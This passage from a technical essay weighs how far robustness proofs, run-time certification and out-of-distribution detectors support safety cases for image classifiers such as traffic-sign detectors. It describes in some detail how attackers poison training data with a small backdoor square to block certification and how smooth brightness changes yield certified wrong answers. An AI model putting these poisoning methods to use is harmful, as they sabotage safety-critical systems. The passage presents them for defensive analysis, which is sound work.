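A robustness proof can replace the random points in step 3. If a verifier proves the correct answer for the whole cell, λᵢ is zero. If it proves only part of the cell, the cautious choice is to count the rest as wrong, so λᵢ is the unproved share. (Both papers have the proved share here, evidently a slip.)

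For images, partial proofs count for almost nothing under this rule. Dong and colleagues used a radius of 0.1 around CIFAR-10 images, or about 25 brightness steps. A proof for 8 steps covers 31% of that range for each of an image's 3,072 values, but only 0.31 to the power 3,072 of the volume, or about 10 to the power −1,547, so nearly all of the volume remains unproved. Cells small enough for verifiers to prove in full would be even more numerous than the 5 to the power 3,072 cells of radius 0.1.

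### Adapting the model to images

For images, the teams therefore estimated λᵢ by sampling instead of proof. They also trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and can rebuild an approximate image from the list. They compressed each handwritten digit into 8 numbers and each CIFAR-10 photograph into 16, and estimated the operational profile in this smaller space.

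In the first version of the model, Zhao and colleagues ranked the cells of the compressed space by probability and tested only the most likely ones. They tested 170,000 cells for digits at 0.43 seconds each (about 20 hours of computing) and 23,000 for photographs at 6.74 seconds each (about 43 hours). Dong and colleagues instead drew images at random and weighted each result by the image's estimated probability.

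The table shows the results of the first version, in percent. The third column gives every cell the same weight, and the last weights the cells by how likely they are in use:

| Data | Error on the test set | Average λᵢ, equal weights | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, main example | 1.80 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Points, sparse data | 8.00 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Points, dense data | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
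| MNIST digits | 2.35 | 10.66 | 3.65 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 8.53 | 23.81 | 23.44 |

Weighting can change the estimate substantially. In the main example, it raises the estimate because errors cluster around the class boundary in the middle of the square, where inputs are also most common. For digits, it cuts the estimate by about two thirds.

The estimates of λ for the points are lower than the test-set error, by a factor of almost ten for the sparse data, which raises doubts about the model. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the network's robustness. But the model assumes that the collected data follow the operational profile. If the test points do too, the test error is itself an unbiased estimate of λ, and the two figures should roughly agree.

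The rule for empty cells probably explains part of the gap. If the network gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell, that answer wins the vote and the cell counts as free of errors. Sparse data leave more cells empty, and the gap is much larger for the sparse data than for the dense data.

The upper bound for the main example is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%, so it does not reveal this problem. (Calculating it from the formula and the published variance would give 0.88%, still less than half the test error.) This narrow range depends on assuming that errors in the estimates for different cells are independent. The bumps in the density estimate have a width of 0.2, or 50 cells, so neighbouring cells share almost all their data and their errors will tend to be correlated. Dong and colleagues concede that independence is hard to justify in practice.

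For the images, the estimates are higher than the test error because the model also counts errors on noisy versions of each image. It assumes that all changes within a cell are equally likely. The 23% estimate for photographs is therefore relevant to a product only if the disturbances it meets resemble that noise. Dong and colleagues say a safety case has to justify this.

### Comparing training methods

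Dong and colleagues also used the model to compare ordinary with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training nearly doubled the test error, from 8.5% to 16.3%, but reduced the estimated λ because the network was much more robust to noisy images. Adversarial training also reduced λ for a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects.

The result was less favourable for a real ground robot that had to recognise five traffic signs. Adversarial training lowered its average precision, a common accuracy measure for object detectors, from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues conclude that such a large loss can make the system less reliable despite the added robustness. Certified accuracy alone would not reveal this, because it excludes correct answers on inputs that lack a certificate, however common those inputs are in use.

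### The difficulties the researchers concede

Learning the operational profile is the hardest step. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input values, so nearly all of them contain no observations. The estimate also depends heavily on the width of the bumps. Dong and colleagues expect the profile to be easier to learn for self-driving cars, whose developers have data from millions of miles of driving.

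Compression makes the profile easier to estimate, but it also changes the images on which the classifier is tested. The later version rebuilds an image from its short list of numbers and then adds changes to it. Rebuilding the underwater images kept the main objects but blurred the background. λᵢ therefore describes the classifier's behaviour on rebuilt images, which may differ from its behaviour on the original camera images. Full coverage would also still require checking the same number of pixel-level cells.

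The teams list four more open problems: finding the true class of a cell without labelled data, knowing how inputs are distributed within a cell, detecting very rare errors efficiently, and choosing a fair sample from so many cells. They doubt that any equally rigorous model can rely on weaker assumptions.

### Why the unknown cells dominate

A simple example shows where the developer's effort should go. Suppose verifiers have proved that the classifier answers correctly throughout the cells that make up 90% of use, and sampling has found an error rate of 0.001 in cells that make up another 9%. Nothing is known about the remaining 1%, so the developer counts every input there as an error.

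| Share of use | Evidence | λᵢ | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Proof for the whole cell | 0 | 0 |
| 9% | Random sampling | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| 1% | None | 1 | 0.01 |
| Total | | | 0.01009 |

The unknown 1% accounts for more than 99% of λ. If the developer also proved the correct answer for the 9%, λ would fall only from 0.01009 to 0.01. Evidence for half of the unknown cells would cut λ almost in half.

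Zhao and colleagues suggest evaluating the most likely cells until they cover, say, 99% of use. For the remaining cells, they allow assuming either the worst case, as in the table, or the average of the evaluated cells. Assuming the average would lower λ from 0.01009 to about 0.00009, more than a hundredfold, without any new evidence. This assumption is hard to defend in a safety case because the unevaluated cells are the rarest and may well be the most difficult.

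The developer must also estimate the unknown part, which is the share of inputs that fall outside the evaluated cells. To show with 95% confidence that this share is at most 0.01%, the developer needs 30,000 independent inputs that all fall inside the cells. These inputs do not need labels, so this takes much less work than measuring an error rate.

### Proving robustness for every input

Global robustness verification covers the whole input space instead of sampling from it. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) defines the property over a box that sets a lower and an upper limit for each input value. Roughly, a network is (ε, δ)-globally robust if any two inputs in the box within distance ε of each other have outputs that differ by at most δ.

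*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) studies a version of global robustness that makes an exception near class boundaries by requiring robustness only at inputs the network classifies with high enough confidence. A proof would cover all such inputs, including images that nobody has collected yet.

Such proofs are much harder than local ones because the verifier has to compare two runs of the network, and neither input is fixed. According to the same paper, earlier verifiers for this property could handle at most tens of neurons, while local verifiers can handle thousands. The paper's new method handles larger networks, but image classifiers are still far larger than those. The property is also stricter than a product needs, because it covers confident answers to meaningless noise as well as to road signs.

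A Lipschitz bound, such as the one Tobler and colleagues use, gives a similar guarantee with much less computation because it holds for every input.

Neither kind of global guarantee shows that the network's answers are correct. The network could be confidently wrong about every snow-covered stop sign, and no small change to the image would correct the error. The developer still needs a labelled sample to estimate how often confident answers are wrong, and the 3/n bound applies to that sample too.

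### Estimates for each situation

Another option is to use far fewer and larger cells that correspond to conditions people can recognise, such as fog at dawn. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the conditions of use into situations, estimate performance in each, and weight the results by how often each situation occurs. For each situation, the estimated success rate is

(successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2)

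The added numbers pull the estimate towards one half when there is little data. Herd and colleagues tested the method on an object detector and 10,000 road images from the Berkeley DeepDrive collection. They counted how many of the people in the images the detector found:

| Situation | People in the images | Found | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% |
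| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% |

The poor result in fog barely changes the overall figure, because fewer than one person in 1,000 in this collection appears in fog. Only 22 people do, so even if their results were independent, the true success rate in fog could be anywhere from about 8% to 45%. The range is probably wider, since several people may appear in the same foggy image and their results are then unlikely to be independent. Even so, the developer can use the result to decide where to collect more data or restrict use.

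Separate estimates for each situation also let the developer recalculate the overall success rate without new tests when the operational profile changes, provided that performance within each situation stays the same. For example, if 10% of the people a car meets were in fog at dawn or dusk, the overall rate would fall from 65% to about 61%.

Each condition added to the method multiplies the number of situations it must cover. Ten conditions with three levels each would give 59,049 situations, many with little or no data. Showing an error rate below 0.1% in each of the 108 combinations that Shahbeigi and colleagues derived for a vehicle camera would require 324,000 independent images in total, with no errors. The estimates also leave out any condition that nobody thought to list, such as smoke from a roadside fire.

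Herd and colleagues do not use robustness proofs. A developer could add them by calculating certified accuracy separately for each situation, to see whether the classifier is less robust to small changes in fog or at night. But each situation is far too broad for a verifier to prove the classifier correct throughout it, so the error rate there still has to be estimated from samples.

### Which guarantees are achievable

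Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, distinguish guarantees by strength. A deterministic guarantee rules out failures altogether, which they consider infeasible in practice because the environment is too uncertain. A probabilistic guarantee rules them out with a stated probability, but practical methods for obtaining tight ones are missing. They therefore aim for a weaker, statistical guarantee:

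P(error rate ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

The 3/n bound has this form. For 10,000 passes, ε is 0.0003 and δ is 0.05.

Bensalem and colleagues do not expect a neural network to achieve even this on its own. Engineers can sometimes argue that a conventional safety-critical program may be completely free of faults, but that argument is not credible for neural networks because their failures are too easy to find. The researchers propose adding a monitor that records the network's inner features for earlier inputs and groups them into boxes. The monitor accepts a new answer only if the new input's features fall into a box associated with correct answers.

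The guarantee would then have two parts, a limit on the error rate within each box and a limit on how often new inputs fall outside all the boxes. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two to future work. Limiting the error rate within each box takes a lot of data, since a box with 30 recorded inputs and no errors supports a bound no tighter than about 10%. The monitor could use fewer, larger boxes, but these would be more likely to mix easy inputs with difficult ones.

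### The limits of testing

The most critical systems must meet targets far stricter than these samples can demonstrate. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour for civil aircraft, which they do not consider excessive for a critical system. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

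Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing a similar target would require, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. A system that handles ten inputs per second receives 360,000 in that time, so its failure probability per input can be at most 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. A single copy that just met the target would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

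A bound of 10⁻⁹ per input requires three billion inputs. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each recording ten images per second, could collect them in under four days, but successive frames are not independent, and a person labelling one image per second would need 95 years without a break. Even if the classifier made no errors on these inputs, a bound of 10⁻⁹ per input at ten inputs per second is 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 36,000 times the aircraft target. A road-sign classifier may not need to meet such a target on its own, since one misread frame matters little if the classifier reads the next frames correctly.

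Finding and fixing errors does not solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini examined test data from a command and control system whose developers tried to fix the cause of each failure. When the average time between failures reached 289 time units, testing had lasted 22 times that long, and when the average reached 1,054, testing had lasted 70 times that long. The most frequent faults appear first, so each later fix removes a rarer one and improves reliability less. Any fix may also introduce a new fault, and only a long run without failures can provide confidence that it has not. For a neural network, the usual fix is retraining, which changes all the weights at once. The seed study by Le and Cao suggests that the effect on robustness can be very unpredictable.

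Littlewood and Strigini point out that when a program gives a correct result for one input, that is no reason to expect a correct result for a slightly different one. A local robustness proof provides such a reason, which ordinary software testing does not, but only for inputs within the proof's region, and new photographs almost always fall outside it. Littlewood and Strigini also found that combining testing with other kinds of evidence raises the level of reliability that engineers can demonstrate, but not to the levels such systems require.

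The limit depends on how often the system must answer. In Butler and Finelli's calculation, a system that receives one input per day would need only 1.3 years of testing to meet the same target if each test takes 0.1 seconds. That figure leaves out the time needed to establish the correct answer for each input. For an image classifier, a person usually has to supply that answer.

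## Does certifying each input at run time close the gap?

Nearly every input in use falls outside the regions verified around test images, so a developer can have the product certify each input as it arrives. If the certifier succeeds, the product uses the classifier's answer. Otherwise the classifier abstains, and the product uses a fallback, such as a simpler program, a human operator or a safe stop. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, distinguish this use of certification from its use in training a network and in measuring the network's certified accuracy on a test set.

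### One margin check per input

A Lipschitz certifier suits run-time certification because the developer computes a bound L for each pair of classes once, before the product goes into service. For each new input, the product runs the network once and accepts the answer if the highest score exceeds every other score by more than L × ε, using the L for that pair.

Suppose a sign classifier gives "stop" a score of 7.2 and "give way" 5.9, with L = 3 for this pair. At ε = 0.3, the lead of 1.3 exceeds 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so this comparison succeeds. At ε = 0.5, the lead would have to exceed 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. It doesn't, so the product would use the fallback.

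This comparison needs only the scores, so its cost does not depend on the size of the network. Tobler and colleagues measured about 8 milliseconds per input for this step, including the time to read and write text. Other methods take far longer:

| Method | Networks | Time per input |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz check, allowing for rounding | Murray's five image classifiers | 2–8 milliseconds on a laptop processor |
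| Linear relaxation, with the verifier GPUPoly | The same five | 92–547 milliseconds on a graphics processor |
| Randomized smoothing, 100,000 copies | Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers | 15 and 110 seconds |
| Branch and bound | Kaulen's standard CIFAR-10 network for 2/255 | Up to 1,000 seconds, with 6.6% of images undecided |

The first two rows come from Murray. A camera that takes ten pictures per second leaves 100 milliseconds for each, which rules out smoothing with that many copies and any branch-and-bound run that takes longer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, conclude that complete verification is too slow even for systems that tolerate an occasional late answer. The single-run shortcuts for smoothing are fast enough, but they guarantee only an average over many inputs, not the result for a particular input.

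### The verified certifier on image classifiers

Tobler and colleagues tested their formally verified certifier on three fully connected ReLU networks. The last three columns give percentages of the 10,000 test images, calculated from their published results:

| Test images | Hidden layers | Hidden neurons | l2 radius | Time to compute L | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Sent to fallback |
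|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 8 | 1,024 | 0.3 | 17 minutes | 95.4 | 0.3 | 4.3 |
| Fashion MNIST clothing | 12 | 1,664 | 0.25 | 20 minutes | 79.5 | 4.1 | 16.4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 8 | 1,536 | 0.141 | 19 hours | 36.0 | 10.2 | 53.9 |

The check filters out many errors, because wrong answers tend to have small margins. On CIFAR-10 the network misclassifies 42% of all images but only 22% of those the certifier accepts. An error rate of 22% would still be far too high for most safety uses, and the fallback would have to handle more than half of the images.

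Murray computed L for the CIFAR-10 network in 19.5 seconds, using ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and a proved limit on its rounding error, so the calculation is easy to repeat after retraining. But unless the product also runs the network in higher precision, the check has to allow for 32-bit rounding, and it then accepts only 18.9% of CIFAR-10 images.

A better network helps more. At the same radius, LipNeXt is correct and certified on 73.2% of CIFAR-10 images, so at most 26.8% would go to the fallback. But nobody has formally verified a certifier for LipNeXt, and Tobler and colleagues' program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms.

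### Verified regions as guards

Slow verifiers can still help if they finish before deployment. Grese and Pasareanu, in University of York guidance (*2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*), suggest grouping the data into clusters whose members all have the same label. A verifier then finds a radius around each cluster's centre within which the network always gives the same answer. The product could use these "safe regions" as guards, accepting an answer only if the new input falls inside one. This check would only require computing the distance to each centre.

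To tolerate a disturbance of size ε, the guard has to be slightly stricter and accept only inputs within r − ε of a centre. An input closer to the edge of a region may be a disturbed version of one just outside it, where the answer could differ.

A guard's advantage over a margin check is that labelled examples of the expected class lie near the input. Its weakness is that the verified regions may cover few inputs. Grese and Pasareanu expect regions around clusters to be larger than those around single points, and their example is a network that predicts whether a driver's reaction will be slow, medium or fast. For photographs, verified regions are so small compared with the differences between pictures that a guard would reject almost every input.

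### What an accepted answer guarantees

Let x be the undisturbed input, which the product never receives, and x′ the input it does receive. Suppose x′ lies within ε of x, and the certifier accepts x′ at radius ε. The classifier then gives the same answer everywhere within ε of x′. That region includes x, so the classifier would have given the undisturbed input the same answer.

An attacker who can move the input by at most ε can therefore make the product abstain but cannot make it act on a different answer. Unlike certified accuracy on a test set, this guarantee does not depend on how well the test images represent real use. It holds even for a snowy road unlike anything in the test set, provided that the snow is part of x and only the further disturbance has to stay within ε.

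The product cannot check whether the disturbance stayed within ε, because it does not have x. A certificate for x′ is no evidence that it did, because an adversarial example can also have a certificate, as *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) points out.

### Certified wrong answers

If the classifier would misclassify the undisturbed sign, the certificate shows only that it misclassifies the disturbed sign in the same way. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require the true class at run time, which no current method can provide.

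An attacker can exploit this by moving an image far beyond ε, deep into the territory of a wrong class. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, did so with large but smooth changes in brightness that left the picture looking natural. They attacked classifiers protected by randomized smoothing and compared the certified radii of the misclassified images with those of natural ones:

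| Test images | Noise σ | Average radius, natural images | Average radius, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |

The certificates are all valid, since each guarantees only that the classifier's answer is stable. On CIFAR-10, requiring a larger certified radius would have rejected more natural images than attacked ones. The attack was weaker on ImageNet at the higher noise level, but in that test it targeted only ten of the 999 wrong classes.

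Even without an attack, an unfamiliar input can have a large certified radius, because the radius depends on the margin and not on whether the input resembles the training data. In Tobler and colleagues' networks, which have no added constants, doubling every input value doubles every score, and therefore doubles the margin and the certified radius. If such a network classifies a faint smudge as a 3, it gives a smudge twice as bright the same label and twice the certified radius, although the brighter smudge looks no more like a 3.

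### Forced rejections

Abstaining is safe only if the fallback can handle the inputs passed to it. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) shows how an attacker can overload the fallback. The attacker adds a small white square to some training images and gives those images random labels. The network cannot learn a consistent answer for images with the square, so its margins on them tend to be small and certification fails. The network behaves almost normally on images without the square, so the developer's tests reveal little.

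They tested this on a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes, using a small convolutional network with certified training. The extra images amounted to 1% of the training data. The table gives the percentage of answers certified:

| l∞ radius | Normal network | Poisoned network, no square | Poisoned network, with square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 (1.3 brightness steps) | 83.2 | 82.2 | 40.8 |
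| 0.01 (2.6 brightness steps) | 73.4 | 73.5 | 32.2 |

Suppose a system classifies 2,000 such images an hour, and a person spends five seconds on each one it rejects. At the smaller radius, the poisoned network's rejections normally take about 30 minutes of work per hour. If every image carries the square, they take about 99 minutes, which is more than one person can do.

An attacker who controls the training, such as a supplier, can do more damage. In one digit classifier, the square left accuracy at 98.6% but reduced the share of certified answers at radius 0.05 from about 95% to zero. The paper's abstract attributes this drop to 1% poisoned data, but its tables show it only for an attacker who controls the training. Lorenz and colleagues also tried three existing defences against backdoors. Two detected nothing, and the third, which removes inactive neurons, restored only part of the lost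 certification.

Poisoning sometimes led to certified wrong answers instead of rejections. Five digit classifiers were each given certified training for a different radius. Their accuracy averaged 8.8% on images with the square. The classifier trained for radius 0.05 had certificates for 93.6% of its answers on these images, so most of those certified answers must have been wrong.

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the fallback must be able to carry the system's full load, and they call for guarantees on how often an attacker can force a rejection. A Lipschitz certifier offers a partial guarantee. Moving an input by ε can reduce its certified radius by at most ε, so if the check requires a radius of ε, an input with a radius above 2ε still passes after any change of size up to ε. LipNeXt is correct and certified on 58.8% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 72/255. If the check requires a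 radius of 36/255, an attacker limited to that distance can neither alter nor block the answer on those images. The white square is far outside such limits, because its 16 pixels amount to an l2 change of 4 on the black background of a digit.

Rejections also occur without an attacker. Even the normal network in the traffic-sign test leaves about one answer in six uncertified at the smaller radius. Lighting matters too. In a network without bias terms, halving an image's brightness halves its certified radius, so if dusk halves the brightness, a radius of 0.5 in daylight would drop to 0.25 and fail a required 0.3. Many signs could then fail the check together, when a driver asked to take over also sees less well. If the fallback is to stop the car, frequent rejections are themselves a hazard. A safety case therefore needs evidence of how often rejections occur in each condition of use and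 how well the fallback performs there.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector tests whether an input resembles the classifier's training data, which a certifier does not check. It typically scores how unusual the input is and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The feature monitor proposed by Bensalem and colleagues works similarly.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use a traffic-sign classifier to separate three kinds of problem input:

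- A Chinese sign lies outside the intended conditions of use for a car built for Europe.
- A rare European sign lies within those conditions, but the training images include too few examples of it.
- The training images cover another sign adequately, but the network failed to learn it.

A detector that compares inputs with the training images has a good chance of catching the Chinese sign and may catch the rare one. It will probably miss the sign that the network failed to learn, because that sign resembles the training images. A certifier may miss all three if their margins are large. A detector can also help reveal gradual changes, such as a camera that blurs with age, if the product records the alarms and somebody reviews them. Hodge and colleagues want developers to decide in advance what the system should do when a monitor raises an alarm.

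Detectors can miss unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flag familiar ones, and both errors affect safety. Suppose 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of familiar inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, it catches 95 unfamiliar ones, misses five and raises 495 false alarms. About five in six alarms are false, and the fallback must handle them all in addition to the inputs the certifier rejects. The classifier's certificate also does not cover the detector, so a small change to the input might suppress an alarm while the wrong answer remains certified.

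The developer can measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary operating data, but measuring the miss rate requires unfamiliar inputs. By the 3/n bound, the detector must flag all of 300 independent unfamiliar examples to show with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1% of them. The result applies only to the mix of unfamiliar inputs in that sample, so a sample of foreign signs and heavy fog gives no bound for smoke or a cracked lens.

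## Which claim in a safety case can a robustness proof support?

A robustness proof concerns one network, a list of inputs and a region around each input. A safety case starts with a way somebody could get hurt. The proof counts as safety evidence only if a chain of claims connects it to that harm.

### From a hazard to a requirement on the network

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building this chain. Paterson and colleagues explain its six stages with a system that has to detect stop signs:

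| Stage | Task | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Derive the component's safety requirements from the system's | Detect a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres |
| 2. Requirements | Translate these into measurable properties of a network | Reach a mean average precision of 0.90 in all listed conditions |
| 3. Data | Collect relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data | Remove German signs that UK roads do not have |
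| 4. Learning | Train candidate networks and justify the choice | Weigh missed stop signs against false ones |
| 5. Verification | Test on independent data and, where possible, prove properties | Add images of half-hidden signs in fog and low light |
| 6. Deployment | Check the network inside the real system | Repeat the verification after shortening the weights for the car's computer |

To derive the 95% figure, the engineers first decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, for example by comparison with a careful human driver. They then estimate how many stop signs the car will meet in that distance, and allow for the camera photographing each sign many times. The 80-metre distance depends on the car's speed and its worst braking performance. Two further requirements limit false stop signs to under 1% of frames, because needless braking can cause a rear-end collision,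 and limit errors in a sign's position to 1.2 metres.

In stage 2, the engineers also list the conditions in which the network must perform. The example has six conditions: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. Each has three or four levels, which gives 1,728 combinations before anyone removes the impossible ones.

A proof can be used as evidence at stage 5, where the developer must show that the verifier proved the formal property, that the analysed model adequately represents the real network and its environment, and that the formal property captures the intent of the safety requirement. The last of these is the hard part for local robustness. The stop-sign requirements concern detection rates across frames and weather, and none mentions small changes to an image, so even a thousand proofs at 8/255 would not show that the detector finds signs in 95% of frames.

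Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that measures of local robustness may not be meaningful for safety, so their example proof uses a formula for fog, where ε is the amount of fog. In their illustrative plot, the network meets its requirement up to ε = 0.5. The developer must then argue that fog stays below that level in normal operation.

### Harmless errors and dangerous right answers

A wrong classification is often harmless. A car travelling at 50 km/h takes just under six seconds to cover 80 metres, and in that time a camera taking ten pictures a second records a road sign ahead about 57 times. If the classifier misreads two of these pictures, the car can still act on the other 55.

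An average can hide the errors that do matter. One detector might miss one frame in 20 for every sign, while another misses one sign in 20 in every frame. Both detect signs in 95% of all frames, but with the second, the car drives through junctions without stopping. Proofs about single images cannot be used to distinguish these detectors either.

The direction of an error also matters. Dong and colleagues treat misreading a red traffic light as green as safety-critical, and misreading green as red as a performance issue. But the second error may also be hazardous if the car brakes suddenly in front of other traffic, a hazard noted in the AMLAS example.

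A correct and stable answer can also contribute to an accident. Paterson and colleagues describe a sign beside a motorway that applies only to vehicles taking the exit. If the system classifies the sign correctly but gets its location wrong, the car may stop on the main carriageway. They also report an unforeseen hazard that emerged during the deployment of a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. The system classified a case correctly but marked too little of the tissue on the map. A valid robustness proof for the classification would not have covered this problem.

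### Proofs in an argument about failure rates

Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, use proofs to support a claim about how often a network fails. They accept that local robustness supports only low-level claims and cannot by itself justify the safety of a system. In their argument, evidence from development, including proofs, gives the assessor some initial confidence in a failure rate, and data from operation then raise that confidence.

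In their example, a classifier takes one input, such as a sensor reading between 0 and 1, and every reading is equally likely. A verifier proves that the classifier is correct on intervals that cover 96% of the range. The error rate is then at most 4%, unless the verifier has a bug or some reading inside an interval belongs to another class. If the assessor puts the chance of such a flaw at 10%, the proofs give 90% confidence in an error rate of at most 4%.

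Now suppose the classifier handles 30 independent readings in use without an error. To claim an error rate of at most 10%, a cautious assessor considers every belief that fits the 90% figure and takes the least favourable. That belief puts 90% of the probability at an error rate of exactly 4% and the other 10% just above an error rate of 10%. The chance of 30 correct answers is 0.96³⁰ = 0.294 in the first case and 0.90³⁰ = 0.042 in the second, so the confidence becomes

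(0.9 × 0.294) / (0.9 × 0.294 + 0.1 × 0.042) ≈ 98%

The 3/n bound already gives 95% confidence in the same claim without any proofs, so the proofs add little here. More test data cannot raise confidence in the 4% figure itself above 90%, because under the least favourable belief, the remaining probability can always sit just above 4%.

The method gives the proofs almost no weight for photographs, because the verified regions cover practically none of the images a camera will take. It suits networks that have only a few inputs and whose verified regions can cover most of the operating range. Even for these networks, Zhao and colleagues consider how to justify a number for the assessor's doubt an open problem.

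Dong and colleagues connect such a failure rate to the whole system with argument templates in the CAE notation. They replace the top claim, that the system is acceptably safe, with the claim that it meets all its safety requirements. To find those requirements, a team runs a hazard and operability study, which applies guide words such as "too late" or "wrong value" to each flow of data. In their underwater inspection vehicle, a wrong value from the object detector can lead to erratic navigation, then a collision with the structure under inspection. The team arranges such chains into a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into an accident, and uses it to decide how often each component may fail.

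The template for the classifier then has to support a claim of this form:

with confidence 1 − α, the probability of a safety-related misclassification per input is at most P

Here, an "input" is the first frame in which an object is visible, which makes it more reasonable to treat inputs as independent. Each modelling assumption becomes a side claim that needs its own support. A robustness proof can appear only near the bottom of the argument, as one way to estimate the error rate in a small cell of the input space. Dong and colleagues do not develop the claims about locating objects, detecting them in time and tracking them.

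A small fault tree shows how the reliability required of the classifier depends on the rest of the system. Suppose the car misses a stop sign only if both the camera and the map fail, and the target is at most one missed sign in a million. If the map lacks one sign in 1,000 and the two failures are independent, the camera can miss up to one in 1,000 and still meet the target. But the signs missing from the map may be temporary ones at roadworks, which look unusual. If the camera misses 5% of those, the car misses 50 signs in a million. Zhao and colleagues warn about this kind of dependence, in which a difficult input causes both channels to fail. Robustness proofs for photographs of ordinary signs do not rule it out.

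### The objection that no safety claim needs the proof

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) go further than the 2019 judgement that proofs of local robustness give limited confidence. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, a report from the British and Japanese TIGARS project on self-driving vehicles, they "fail to see the claim" about an autonomous system's safety that such a proof could support.

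They repeat the 2019 objections about arbitrary regions, unpredictable inputs and covered stop signs. They add that pixel distance is a poor measure of what people see, so choosing another ε does not solve the problem. They also consider fragility an intrinsic property of classifiers that cannot be patched, and conclude that research on local robustness is not a priority for critical real-time systems.

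Bloomfield and colleagues still see promise in verification where engineers can specify the required behaviour, as they can for a network that replaces a table of collision-avoidance advice. They expect this to be possible for some planning components of a self-driving car too. No such specification exists for a camera system, so they recommend making the overall system rely less on the network, for instance by using safety monitors and diverse components.

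This objection is about relevance, so faster verifiers and higher certified accuracy would not resolve it. A proof can be correct and complete but still unrelated to anything the safety case has to show.

### How far the replies succeed

A robustness proof could help support a claim that a classifier meets a performance requirement under stated conditions, such as "daylight, with a camera in normal order". Camera noise can occur under those conditions, and a norm describes it fairly well. Shahbeigi and colleagues argue that developers should always state a performance requirement together with the exact conditions in which it must hold.

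Suppose a sign fills 32 by 32 pixels, and the camera's noise in daylight is independent and Gaussian, with a standard deviation of one brightness step on the 0 to 255 scale. Fewer than one in 10,000 pairs of photographs of the same motionless sign will then differ by more than 8 steps in any pixel value. A proof at radius 8/255 around the first photograph therefore almost always covers the second, and the noise measurement justifies the choice of radius. But if the noise doubles at dusk, nearly every pair will differ by more than 8 steps in at least one value, so the proof will rarely cover the second photograph.

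A developer could support much the same claim with far less computing by adding random noise to the images and counting errors. The advantage of the proof is that it covers every pattern of change within 8 steps, whether random noise, stripes from a faulty sensor or traces of image compression.

Another reply is that proofs can help estimate reliability. This can work for networks with few inputs, as the calculation with a single sensor reading shows, but proofs add almost nothing to the estimate for networks that classify photographs.

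The exact region matters least when a proof fails, because a counterexample is a real error of the network, and the developer can learn from it even if that exact image would never occur in use. If most of the stop signs that fail verification are faded, the developer should collect more pictures of faded signs. In AMLAS, violations found in stage 5 can lead to changes in the robustness requirements in stage 2 and the data in stage 3.

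Repairing a network after finding a counterexample may do harm. In Dong and colleagues' sign-recognising robot, adversarial training cut precision on one-way signs from 0.99 to 0.52. A developer should therefore treat a counterexample as a reason to investigate, and measure ordinary errors again after any change.

These replies leave much of the objection unanswered. The point about attackers still holds, because no small region includes a covered sign. So does the point about future inputs, which only a representative sample can address. The bound is still arbitrary in any proof that uses 8/255 merely because other researchers do. Bloomfield and colleagues go too far only in suggesting that a proof supports no claim at all. It can support a claim about bounded sensor noise, but that claim matters for safety only if noise could plausibly cause the hazard. If simple tests show that daylight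 noise almost never changes the classifier's answer, few assessors would doubt the claim even without a proof.

### An argument fragment for a traffic-sign classifier

Suppose a developer has 2,000 daylight images of stop signs from the car's own camera, cropped to 32 by 32 pixels. The classifier recognises 1,800 of them. At ε = 8/255, a verifier proves 1,300 robust, finds counterexamples for 350 and leaves 150 undecided. The argument could run as follows:

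1. **Hazard:** the car enters a junction without stopping.
2. **System requirement:** the perception system detects each stop sign in at least 95% of frames within 80 metres.
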